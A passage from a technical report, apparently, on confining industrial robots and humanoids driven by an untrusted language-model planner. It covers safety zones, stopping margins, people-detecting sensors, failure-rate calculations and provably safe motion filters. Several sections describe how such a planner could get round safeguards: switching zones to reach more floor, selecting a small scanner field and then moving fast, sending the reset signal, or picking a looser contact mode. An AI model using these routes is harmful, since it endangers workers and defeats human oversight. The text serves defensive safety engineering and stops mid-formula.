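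The manufacturer Universal Robots uses flat boundaries called safety planes, which limit either the tool alone or the tool and the elbow, according to its *Configurable Safety Functions*. The choice matters because an arm can often reach the same point with its elbow in different places. If the plane limits only the tool, a programmer who always keeps the elbow up may never notice that the elbow is not limited, but a planner, or the path software below it, may choose a pose with the elbow down. DGUV advises that, depending on the hazard, a safety function should monitor individual axes as well as the tool.

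Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* says that the safety system does not monitor whether the gripper works. A safety plane can keep the gripper out of a walkway but does not prevent it from opening.

ABB lets the integrator enclose the arm and the tool in simple shapes. *Installation and commissioning*, a chapter on setting up an ABB arm, lists spheres, capsules and lozenges. The templates typically contain one or two shapes for the arm and one for the wrist, which suits an ordinary application with a small tool. However, having SafeMove does not guarantee that a robot is confined. The factory safety configuration is empty, and in ABB's comparison of the options, SafeMove Standard has no safe zones, while SafeMove Premium+ has up to 16 zones and 16 tools.

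### The margin at the boundary

A robot that crosses a limit at speed stops some distance beyond it. ABB warns that braking starts only after the violation, and its *CRB 15000 Product Manual* tells integrators to allow for the stopping distance when programming the limits. If the robot must not cross the edge of a walkway, the limit must be at least the stopping distance short of that edge.

FANUC calculates the distance as the speed times the scan time, plus the distance the arm travels through its own momentum. With the constant deceleration a that the previous section used, the margin m at speed v is

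m = v·T_scan + v²/(2a)

where T_scan is 0.008 s. The table gives the margin for an arm that brakes at 4 m/s², and for the same arm with a load that halves its deceleration.

| Speed towards the boundary | Margin at 4 m/s² | Margin at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.01 m | 0.02 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.26 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.57 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.52 m | 1.02 m |

Braking accounts for almost all of this distance, since at 1.5 m/s the arm travels only 12 mm during one scan. The margins are much smaller than the separation distances for people because they don't have to allow for detecting a person, or for the person's walking speed or outstretched arm.

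Suppose the integrator of the example cell set the limit 0.15 m short of the walkway's edge because the old program never approached it faster than 1 m/s. If the planner drives the arm into the limit at 1.5 m/s, the gripper stops 0.14 m inside the walkway. With the heavy load, it stops 0.42 m inside, even though the limit triggers correctly in both cases. As with the protective field, the margin must be calculated from the highest speed the safety controller permits and the heaviest load within the arm's reach.

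A fixed margin wastes space whenever the arm moves slowly, so FANUC offers stop position prediction. The system estimates where the arm would come to rest if power were cut now, and stops the arm as soon as that point reaches the limit. A slow arm can then work within about a centimetre of the boundary, while a fast one stops farther away. In the default mode, the estimate uses stored stopping distances for the type of robot, so its accuracy depends on how well those values fit the actual load. FANUC warns that the prediction fails for an axis without a mechanical brake, because the axis moves freely once the power is off.

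The type of stop also changes the margin. The arm leaves its programmed path during a category 0 stop but can stay on it during a category 1 stop. Staying on the path is usually an advantage, but a path from an untrusted planner may cross the boundary. FANUC's system can also delay the power cut in a category 1 stop by up to 2 seconds. The drives normally slow the arm during that time, but if a fault kept it moving at 1.5 m/s, it would travel 3 m before the power went off. FANUC's examples use category 0 for workspace limits.

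ABB's Safe Brake Ramp function reduces this risk by monitoring the deceleration. If the integrator excludes the robot from the safety configuration, a fixed one-second delay replaces the monitoring.

ISO 10218-1:2025 also lists a stopping-time limit and a stopping-distance limit. The integrator sets a maximum stopping time or distance, and the robot may move only as fast as that maximum allows in its current pose and with its current load. For a stopping distance of 0.3 m, the formula above gives a maximum speed of 1.52 m/s at a deceleration of 4 m/s², but only 1.08 m/s at 2 m/s². In a cell with a planner, these limits are more useful than a plain speed limit because they keep the margin constant as the commands vary. They still require the correct payload value, which should not come from the planner.

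### Sensors that detect people

Each common type of sensor leaves some part of the cell unobserved.

A light curtain consists of two posts with a row of infrared beams between them. If something blocks a beam, the curtain switches off its output signals. Depending on the spacing of the beams, it can detect a hand or even a finger, but only while it is between the posts. A person who has walked through the curtain no longer blocks any beam, so the output is the same as for an empty cell. People may also reach over or under the curtain, and a shiny surface close to the beams can reflect light past an obstacle to the receiver.

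A pressure mat detects a person's weight for as long as they stand on it, but it misses anyone who steps over it or stands beside it.

A safety laser scanner, like the one in the example cell, covers an area rather than a line, so it continues to detect a person who stands still inside that area. It measures in a single plane, so it misses an arm stretched out above that plane. It also can't detect anything behind a solid object. This is usually harmless, because an object left in the protective field stops the robot. However, furniture that the integrator has excluded from the field doesn't stop the robot, and a person can stand behind it undetected.

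Most safety scanners store several sets of fields, and input signals select the active set. This lets a cell use a large field while the arm moves fast and a small one while it moves slowly. When the scanner switches to the large field, somebody may already be standing inside it, closer to the arm than the calculation allows. The scanner therefore has to switch early enough to detect that person and stop the robot before the arm speeds up.

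Three-dimensional systems monitor a volume. Some compare images from two cameras, and others, called time-of-flight systems, measure how long light takes to return from each point. The volume must stop short of the floor, or the sensor would register the floor as an obstacle. DGUV points out that someone could get under the volume undetected if the gap exceeds 200 mm. It permits a gap of up to 300 mm only if a risk assessment shows that this is adequate.

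The upper edge is also a problem because a person may reach over it. In DGUV's worked example, an upper edge at 2200 mm is high enough for a sensor that detects 55 mm objects, and 1400 mm is high enough for one that detects 70 mm objects. The finer sensor needs the higher edge because its required distance is so short that a person's reach over a lower edge could exceed it. DGUV's summary reverses this, giving 2400 mm for coarse sensors and 1400 mm for fine ones. Only the worked example follows from the calculation, so an integrator with a fine sensor should not rely on 1400 mm. ISO 13855 covers 3D systems but gives no specific rules for positioning their zones, so DGUV had to adapt the existing rules.

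Radar sends out microwaves and mainly detects movement, which can include the chest movement of a person breathing. Dust, smoke and poor light affect it much less than they affect optical sensors, but metal blocks it. Its resolution is coarse, so an integrator should assume it detects a body and not a hand, and add the full reach of a person's arm to the separation distance. The robot also moves, so the radar's field must normally end short of the robot arm.

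These sensors used to be separate from the robot's own safety functions, but manufacturers are beginning to join the two. ABB added a calculation for laser scanners to SafeMove in version 7.15 of its robot software, and a function for speed and separation monitoring in version 7.18. This makes sense because the safety controller already has the arm's speed. But the assessment ABB cites, by the Swedish research institute RISE, refers to the safety functions in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. A buyer who needs conformity with the 2025 edition would have to ask for newer evidence.

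### Restarting after a stop

A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after the cause of the stop has gone. Whether it needs a manual reset depends on the sensor's blind spots. A clear signal from a light curtain doesn't mean that the cell is empty, so someone has to press a reset button outside the cell. The button must be out of reach from inside, and the person pressing it must be able to see the whole space. If a scanner covers the whole floor, an automatic restart may be acceptable.

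*Safety Signal I/O*, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Robotics, describes both options for the company's arms. With the ordinary protective-stop input, the robot stays in its interrupted state when the signal returns. With another input, the robot resumes without a reset as soon as the signal returns. Doosan attaches a warning to that second input. When it is used, the interlock depends on whether the connected sensor covers every place where a person could be.

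The restart is stricter for software limits. If a FANUC robot has stopped outside its permitted space, a person has to switch to manual mode, hold down a key on the hand-held control panel and steer the arm back; clearing the alarm is not enough. If they release the key too early or move the arm further out, the robot stops again. A planner that drives the arm over a limit therefore cannot bring it back without a person's help.

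Because stop position prediction brings the arm to rest inside the limit, the operator can clear the alarm at once, and the planner may then send the same movement again. Repeated stops do not injure anyone, but they halt production, and a frustrated operator may ask for a larger permitted zone. The planner must also not be able to send the reset signal. If its software can send that signal, for example because a developer wanted the cell to recover by itself overnight, a person trapped behind a light curtain loses the protection of the interlock.

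### Zones that stay, switch or travel

The simplest zone is always active and never changes. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) gives an example for its CRB 15000 arm, a square zone with 3 m sides and a top speed of 434 mm/s. Its position supervision is permanently active, and no signal can switch it off. This is the best design for confining an untrusted planner, because the planner cannot request that the zone be changed or turned off.

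Other zones switch with the task. FANUC's example is a welding robot between two workplaces, each with a pressure mat. Three zones confine the arm:

- An outer zone of 3.0 × 3.6 m is always active.
- A second zone, which keeps the arm away from the left workplace, is active while someone stands on the left mat.
- A third zone does the same for the right workplace and the right mat.

The mats are wired so that a failure restricts the robot. Each mat has two contacts, and the signal that disables its zone is on only while both are closed. If a wire breaks, the signal goes off and the zone becomes active, as though someone were standing on the mat. ABB uses the same convention, in which a signal of 0 activates a supervision function.

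A switched zone can still activate too late. If a person steps onto the left mat while the arm is on the left, the zone becomes active with the arm already outside it. The robot then travels its full stopping distance before it halts, and stop position prediction can't trigger the stop earlier because the limit was not yet active. The mat must therefore be as far from the arm as the separation formula requires.

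FANUC's slow-down zone deliberately delays its speed check when someone is on the mat and the arm leaves the fast area, so that the program has time to slow the arm first. A planner's program, unlike one written for the cell, may not slow the arm in time. If the delay is half a second, an arm that stays at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m before the check begins. The integrator has to add this distance to the margin.

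An integrator can easily create a zone that moves with the robot by accident. When a robot is mounted on a rail, FANUC's software keeps the zone fixed in the workshop if the rail is configured as part of the arm, but the zone moves with the robot if the rail is configured as an auxiliary axis or a separate unit. Universal Robots also measures positions from the robot's base, so its planes move whenever the base does. A 3 m long box that moves with a robot along 5 m of rail can cover 8 m of floor. If the planner commands the rail as well as the arm, the rail needs its own limit.

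### Who selects the active zone

In the welding example, the mats select the zones. The corner coordinates in FANUC's example give an outer zone of 10.8 m² of floor and two inner zones of 7.0 m² each. When both inner zones are active, the arm must stay in their overlap of about 3.5 m². If the planner selected the zones instead, by signalling to the cell which workplace it was about to use, it could reach the left side under one inner zone and the right side under the other. Together the two inner zones cover 10.6 m², or 98% of the outer zone.

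In general, a planner that can switch freely among several zones can send the robot anywhere inside any of them. This combined region is the loosest zone if the zones are nested, but it can be larger than any single zone if they only overlap. Only the always-active outer zone then really confines the robot.

Safety-rated wiring does not stop an attacker from switching zones through the planner's software. Epson's *Safety Inputs* lists three sets of position limits that an integrator can assign to safety inputs on Epson robots. FANUC America's *DCS Safe I/O Connect* advertises zone switching at performance level e, the best of five grades for how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. The grade covers faults in the signal path, which delivers a request from the planner's software just as reliably when an attacker has written it.

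A planner may be able to loosen the robot's safety limits without sending a request. ABB calls a safety function local if it applies only while the robot is in a defined part of its working area. Doosan Robotics similarly lets a zone's own limits override the general ones while the tool is inside. Most such zones tighten the limits, but one type allows higher contact force and less sensitive collision detection, for tasks in which the robot has to press on something. Because the planner can select these looser limits by moving the arm into the zone, the integrator should assess the zone as though its limits applied all the time, and keep people's hands out of it by other means.

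Field switching on a scanner raises the same problem. If the planner's software can select the small field for a task that is supposed to be slow, it can also select that field and then move the robot fast. The safety controller therefore has to enforce the lower speed limit whenever the smaller field is active.

Some cells need to switch zones with the task, which the planner determines. The planner can request a zone, as long as the safety controller grants the request only after a safety-rated measurement confirms the condition that makes the zone acceptable, such as a locked door, an empty mat or a tool in its holder. The controller should not use the planner's description of the situation in this decision.

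Another of FANUC's welding cells works this way. A turntable carries two workpieces, one in front of the robot and one in front of the operator, and each workpiece can also rotate on its own axis. The safety controller lets a workpiece rotate only while the measured angle of the turntable is within 5 degrees of the position that puts that workpiece in front of the robot. Otherwise the workpiece must stay still to within 0.2 degrees. The program has no signal for reporting that the table is in position. It could turn the table into position, but the safety controller stops the system if the table moves while someone is standing on the operator's mat.

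## Failure-rate analysis: how often the safety functions are expected to fail

The software limit and the scanner confine the robot only while their parts work. A sensor can stop responding, a processor can freeze, and the contacts of a power switch can weld together and keep it from opening. Engineers can't rule out such faults, so they estimate how often one would leave a safety function unable to act. This estimate is the PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. It largely determines the function's performance level (PL), a grade from a to e, where e is the best.

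### What each level allows

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, assigns a range of PFH_D to each performance level. A cell that runs 6,000 hours a year will run for 120,000 hours in 20 years. Multiplying 120,000 by the top of each range gives the highest expected number of dangerous failures over that time.

| Performance level | PFH_D | Expected dangerous failures in 20 years, at most |
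|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.36 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.012 |

The 2011 edition of the robot standard required every robot to meet PL d or SIL 2, the safety integrity level with the same failure-rate range. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition keeps this requirement for Class II robots but requires only PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. A Class I arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II.

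At PL d, an integrator should expect at most about one dangerous failure of a given safety function over the working lives of eight such cells. At the weak end of PL b, each robot would have about one such failure in its working life. The lower requirement is reasonable for a light, slow arm that can do little harm, but less so if a planner can have the arm pick up a knife.

### How engineers arrive at the figure

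Engineers calculate a PFH_D from data on the components, because measuring it on a finished robot would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tester would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years of continuous operation on one machine. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from DGUV's research institute, explains the method for the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The robot standard now refers to the 2023 edition, which keeps the method's main elements.

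The calculation starts with the architecture, which the standard sorts into five categories. In categories B and 1, a single chain runs from the sensor through the logic to the power switch, and one fault can disable it. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the chain at intervals. Category 3 usually has two channels, so that the function survives any single fault. Category 4 must also detect such a fault before the function is next needed, or survive an accumulation of undetected faults. The category limits the performance level to at most PL b for category B, PL c for category 1, PL d for category 2, and PL e for categories 3 and 4.

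The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) is a statistical average for a type of component, not a guaranteed lifetime. If the dangerous failure rate λ_D is constant, it equals 1/MTTF_D, and a channel's rate is the sum of its parts' rates. Many manufacturers' data don't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, so engineers assume that half are dangerous. The standard caps a channel's MTTF_D at 100 years, or 2,500 years in category 4, so that very reliable components can't make up for a weak architecture.

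The diagnostic coverage, DC, is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect:

DC = (rate of detected dangerous failures) / (rate of all dangerous failures)

The standard classes diagnostic coverage (DC) as none below 60%, low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Detecting a failure only counts if the system then reaches a safe state in time.

All the channels in the next table have the same MTTF_D, 100 years, which makes the effect of architecture and testing easiest to see. The first figure is 1 divided by the number of hours in 100 years. The other two come from worked examples in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020), a companion to the institute's calculation software.

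| Architecture | DC | PFH_D | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no tests (category 1) | none | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| One channel with tests (category 2) | 90% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two channels with tests (category 4) | 99% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

Two channels help only if they do not fail together. A voltage surge, for example, could destroy both processors at once. The standard addresses such common-cause failures with a checklist of eight countermeasures worth 100 points. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20 points, and physically separating their wiring earns 15. Partly implemented measures earn no points, and a system needs at least 65.

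The simplified method then assumes that common-cause failures occur at 2% of one channel's dangerous failure rate. For the channels in the table, 2% is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is almost the whole PFH_D in the last row. The best result therefore depends mostly on a percentage that the engineer inferred from a checklist. If the true share were 10%, common-cause failures alone would contribute 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system would drop to PL d.

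The result also depends on which faults the engineer counts. The category 4 example is a rotary position sensor that outputs a sine and a cosine, like the resolvers in ABB's robots. Checking that their squares add up to 1 detects nearly all faults in the sensor's electronics, but not a broken link between the motor shaft and the sensor, because a sensor that has stopped turning still outputs a valid pair of values. The manufacturer may exclude this fault from the calculation if the link is strong enough.

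Finally, the engineer adds up the PFH_D of every subsystem in the function. Suppose the scanner in the example cell contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the six circuits that cut power to the joints 1 × 10⁻⁸ each. The total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the stop function reaches only PL d, although each subsystem's own figure is in the range for PL e.

### From a dangerous failure to an injury

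A dangerous failure can injure someone only if the safety function is needed while it is out of order and a person is where the robot can strike them. If people enter the protective field many times a day, a failed scanner will be needed almost at once. A failed software limit could go unnoticed for much longer, because a fixed program would not normally bring the robot near it.

With a language model as the planner, a failure of the software limit is much more likely to lead to a crossing. Suppose the limit is at the weak end of PL d and a yearly check reveals any failure, so that a failure lasts half a year on average. Suppose also that the old program would drive the arm past the limit once in ten years because of some fault. The chance of this happening during a given failure is about 5%, so the 0.12 failures expected in 20 years lead to about 0.006 uncontrolled crossings. If a planner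 tries to cross the limit every day, practically every failure leads to a crossing, and the expected number of failures with at least one crossing rises to about 0.12. The PFH_D is the same in both cases, and the old cell had 20 times fewer such failures only because its program rarely tried to cross the limit.

Exposure does enter the assessment earlier, when an integrator decides which performance level (PL) a function needs. Where no machine-specific standard sets the level, ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph based on three factors: how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. Exposure counts as frequent if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the operating time there. If the injury could be serious and people could scarcely avoid the hazard, the function needs PL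 e when exposure is frequent and PL d when it is rare.

The integrator may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely. Hauke and colleagues explain that the integrator can judge this from the reliability of the ordinary, non-safety controller, such as how likely it is to start a drive by mistake, or from the accident history of comparable machines. Neither argument works for an untrusted planner, because the integrator has to expect hazardous commands from it and a new kind of planner has little accident history. If someone adds such a planner to a cell whose integrator used this reduction, the required level should go back up.

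### When a planner keeps driving into the limits

A planner that constantly pushes the arm against its limits doesn't make the safety electronics fail more often. FANUC's two processors compare positions equally often whether the arm is near a boundary or far from it, and a violation changes only the result of the comparison. The calculation therefore uses a failure rate per hour of operation, not per stop. This assumes the rate stays constant over time, and ISO's draft companion report, ISO/TR 13849-3, tells users to check that the assumption fits their system.

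The standards' general limit on the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act, is a minimum. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 limits its method to high-demand and continuous operation, and excludes low demand, which in functional safety means no more than once a year. IEC TS 63394 (IEC, 2024), a related technical specification for machinery, does not address low demand either. A planner that often triggers the safety function therefore fits the method's assumptions better than a fixed program that never does.

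Category 2 is the exception, because its single channel can fail between two tests and miss the next demand. The tests must normally be at least 100 times as frequent as the demands. A ratio of 25 is acceptable if the engineer adds 10% to the PFH_D, which raises the category 2 figure in the table above from 2.3 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A category 2 function that tests itself once an hour can therefore handle one demand every 100 hours, or every 25 hours with the 10% allowance. If the planner hits the limit every ten minutes, there are six demands for each test, and the calculated figure no longer applies. The ratio doesn't matter if each demand triggers a test that stops the robot before it becomes dangerous.

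In a two-channel system, the demand rate matters less, because the tests have to detect the first failure before a second one occurs. Frequent stops can even help, since a welded contact can be detected only when the switch should open. For such switches, Hauke and colleagues give a minimum test frequency of once a month at PL e, and once a year for a category 3 system at PL d.

Mechanical switches wear out with use, however. Manufacturers describe their life by B10_D, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. With n operations a year, the mean time to dangerous failure is

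MTTF_D = B10_D / (0.1 × n)

Suppose the switch that cuts the motor power has a B10_D of 1.3 million. At 6,000 operating hours a year, one stop an hour gives an MTTF_D of about 2,170 years. One stop a minute reduces it to 36 years. At that rate, 10% of the switches would have failed dangerously after 3.6 years, so the operator would have to replace them by then instead of after 20 years. A cell that needs a person to clear each alarm will never reach 360,000 stops a year, which is another reason to keep the reset signal away from the planner.

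Brakes also wear, and although in normal work they mostly hold an arm that the motors have already stopped, in a category 0 stop they have to halt it at speed. A worn brake may still work but need a longer distance to stop the arm, which doesn't count as a failure in the PFH_D. Hauke and colleagues describe this problem for a paper-cutting guillotine, which has to shut down if it detects that the blade is taking longer to stop, as it may when the brake wears. A robot with a busy planner needs a similar check because its separation distances assume a certain deceleration.

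### Errors the figure leaves out

PFH_D covers random hardware faults. Hauke and colleagues separate these from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or use. Only correcting the mistake removes them. If the integrator draws the box around the table half a metre too wide, both processors enforce the wrong box, and the PFH_D stays the same. Copying the settings to 50 cells copies the error to all of them, whereas random faults would occur in them at different times.

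Software errors are systematic as well. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software, and two or three in well-written software. A performance level therefore requires a disciplined development process, in which someone other than the specification's writer reviews it and testers check each stage of the design. This process makes errors less likely but does not provide a failure rate for those that remain.

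Unforeseen tasks, such as moving the rod that extends beyond the modelled gripper, belong in the same group. No failure rate describes them, because they depend on what is within reach and what the planner does with it. Deliberate interference has no meaningful rate either. The common-cause estimate assumes that two channels rarely fail together, but someone with access to the settings can change both at once.

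In a cell with an untrusted planner, PL d is good evidence that the safety controller will usually be working when the planner makes a mistake, but not that the limits are right for what the planner might do.

### A robot that falls when it loses power

All these calculations assume that cutting the power leaves the robot in a safe state. This is mostly true for a fixed arm, although interrupting a movement can create new risks, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, and may fall on someone nearby.

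*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 paper by Siemens researchers, examined this problem with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 m, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a stop message by radio. The robot then had to come to a standstill and keep its balance, and it could not resume until a person had reset the system.

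The researchers divide the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. To show what each part can achieve, they use failure figures from a Siemens example of an emergency stop for an ordinary machine.

| Part | Ordinary machine | PFH_D | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency stop, not yet calculated |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Similar controller, not yet calculated |
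| Reaction | Two switches that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, onboard computer and balancing software, no figure |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | None |

The ordinary machine easily reaches PL e, with fewer than 0.001 expected dangerous failures in 120,000 hours. However, these figures do not describe the humanoid cell. The detection figure doesn't include a light curtain, and the calculation has yet to be repeated with the cell's own components. The usual methods would work for detection and evaluation.

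The robot's reaction to the stop message depends on its balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously or what share of its own faults it would detect. The software is proprietary and runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. The Siemens team installed an industrial control program on the same computer to receive the stop message, which gives the robot a standard interface but does not establish a failure rate. An arm with its brakes engaged stays put without power or computation, but the humanoid has to keep calculating and moving its joints to stay upright. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a motor at its limit could therefore make it fall during or after the stop.

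Stopping faster is not always safer either. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt could itself cause a fall. The timing budget reflects this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
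| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before a lost connection triggers a stop |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, the sum of the longest times with 39 ms for the radio. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell. But the radio takes 39 ms only if the message gets through. With the full 192 ms, the total is 1.27 seconds and the person covers 2.0 m. A worst-case separation distance should use the longer time and add the reaching distance and the robot's own travel towards the person.

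The researchers also interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, and ran three trials of each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials and never fell. At 95% confidence, 12 trials without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate as high as about one in five stops. The researchers leave full measurements of stopping distance to a later study.

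In this cell, a conventional controller ran a fixed task. A language-model planner could have the robot carry something heavy or lean far forward, so the robot's chance of stopping without a fall would depend on the planner's choices. For now, the study recommends keeping the walking speed within the range from which the robot can recover, and using physical safeguards against falls. Unlike a stopped arm, which a person can normally approach, a humanoid that is standing still can fall on someone, so people should stay outside the area its body could hit. Researchers have trained monitors that predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely. These may reduce the number of falls, but they output a statistical confidence rather than the failure rate that certification needs.

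ISO is developing a standard for such machines. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. ISO has opened consultation on a committee draft, and a separate Part 2 will cover how integrators install these robots. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion around the middle of 2028.

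China's industry ministry is also planning mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry is seeking comments on the plans in December 2026. Manufacturers are not waiting for either set of rules. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) cites a projection that more than 50,000 humanoid robots will be shipped in 2026.

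## Mathematical proof: motion filters that treat the planner as untrusted

A safety controller reacts once the arm has crossed a limit or a person has entered a field. A motion filter is a program between the planner and the motors that checks each movement before the arm makes it and lets through only movements that keep people safe. Researchers have proved that some of these filters work whatever the planner proposes. The proofs rest on assumptions, mostly about people, sensors and computers rather than the planner.

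### Keeping a stop in reserve

The simplest filter changes only the speed. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues built one for an industrial arm (*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2021). It multiplies the speed along the planned path by the highest factor between 0 and 1 that the separation formula allows. They argue that a suitable factor always exists, because 0 stops the arm. However, their calculation also limits how hard the joints may brake, and a fast arm can't stop within one control cycle. If a person appears suddenly, the arm may not be able to slow down as much as the formula requires.

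To fix this, the filter accepts a movement only if the arm can still stop safely afterward. It never has to search for a way out of a dangerous situation, because it plans a safe stop before allowing each movement.

### The reachable-set method

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put such a filter, which they call a shield, under a planner that learns by trial and error. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed it into a system called SARA shield. In the 2022 version, the planner chooses a new target five times a second, and the shield runs the following check 250 times a second:

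1. It calculates a candidate movement, which consists of one 4-millisecond step towards the planner's target and then braking to a standstill along the same path.
2. It calculates everywhere that each part of the person's body could be until the arm has stopped. It represents a body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that grows in all directions at the highest speed the method assumes for people.
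3. It encloses everything the arm could sweep during the candidate movement in capsules too.
4. If the arm's capsules and the person's capsules do not meet, the arm makes the step. The braking movement attached to that step becomes the new reserve.
5. If they do meet, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The spaces in steps 2 and 3 come from what mathematicians call reachable sets. Computing these sets exactly is usually impossible, so the shield uses larger sets that certainly contain them. This may cause unnecessary stops, but it can't make the shield miss a possible collision.

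Suppose the arm moves towards a hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². The step and the stop take 0.129 s, during which the arm travels 33 mm and the hand, at 1.6 m/s, could cover 206 mm. The shield allows the step if the gap is larger than about 0.24 m plus the measurement errors. A laser scanner's field would have to be much deeper, because it must allow for an outstretched arm that the scanner can't see.

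Let H(I) be the space the person could occupy during a time interval I, and R(I) the space the arm could occupy. The candidate passes if H(I) ∩ R(I) = ∅ for every interval I until the arm is at rest. The theorem is that an arm that starts at rest and follows this rule never touches a person while moving, whatever targets the planner sends.

The proof is by induction. At the start, the arm is at rest and therefore safe. Suppose it has a verified stop at some later cycle. If the new candidate passes, the arm takes a safe step and has a new verified stop. If the candidate fails, the arm uses the old stop, which the shield has already checked against everything the person could do before the arm comes to rest. Either way, the arm has a verified stop in the next cycle.

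Nothing in this argument depends on the planner's competence or intentions, so it applies equally to a planner under an attacker's control. It does depend on three other assumptions:

- The sensors measure the positions of people's body parts with an error and a delay below known bounds.
- No body part approaches the arm faster than a set speed, which is 2 m/s in the 2022 paper and 1.6 m/s in the later one.
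- The arm follows its commanded path, including the braking, to within a known error.

Neither the theorem nor ordinary SSM rules out a person walking into a stopped arm. Such collisions ended about 10% of the runs in one of Thumm and Althoff's simulations.

### Tests with learned planners

The 2022 tests took place entirely in simulation, with recorded movements of a person working at the robot's table. Without the shield, the arm hit the person while moving in about 20% of runs. With the shield, it never hit the person while moving, and it reached its target in 65% of runs, about as often as without the shield.

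In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a similar filter on a real Franka arm. One of their planners was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into a mouth, though the measured feeding runs used a printed face instead of a person. Without the filter, the arm broke the safety condition 56% of the time on average by moving too fast for how close a person could be, which does not mean that it hit anyone. With the filter, it never broke the condition, and the tasks succeeded about as often as before (80% against 79%). However, the filter and the scoring probably used the same position measurements, so the test would not have caught cases where the sensors missed a person.

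SARA shield can also allow contact, as in power and force limiting, by keeping the arm's energy below an injury limit that depends on the shape of the striking surface. For a trapped hand, the limit is 0.49 joules for a blunt surface and 0.02 joules for an edge. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg at the point of contact, as in one of the tests, the arm reaches these limits at 0.48 and 0.10 m/s. If the planner has the arm pick up a blade while the shield still assumes a blunt gripper, the shield allows almost five times the safe speed.

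The shield's main advantage over a fixed zone is that the robot gets more work done. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues recorded six people doing jobs such as stacking blocks and driving screws at the robot's table, then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would have completed. The arm completed 6.8% with a fixed stop zone, 59.2% with a shield that prevents all contact, and 92.6% with SARA shield allowing low-energy contact. The test favours the shield because people worked close to the arm throughout and the fixed zone extended 1.17 m from the arm's base. The difference would be smaller in a cell that people only walk past.

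The planner must not control the shield's settings. In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans the task and chooses the mode of the provably safe controller beneath it. One mode stops the arm before any contact, another allows slow contact and a third limits the contact force. The model also picks one of five parameter sets, including ones for beginners and experts. This lets the robot adapt to a user's wishes, but an untrusted planner could choose a mode that allows contact while the arm holds a screwdriver. As with switched zones, a safety-rated measurement should confirm that the conditions for a looser mode are met.

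### Control barrier functions

Another kind of filter uses a control barrier function, h, which gives every state of the robot and the people around it a number. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

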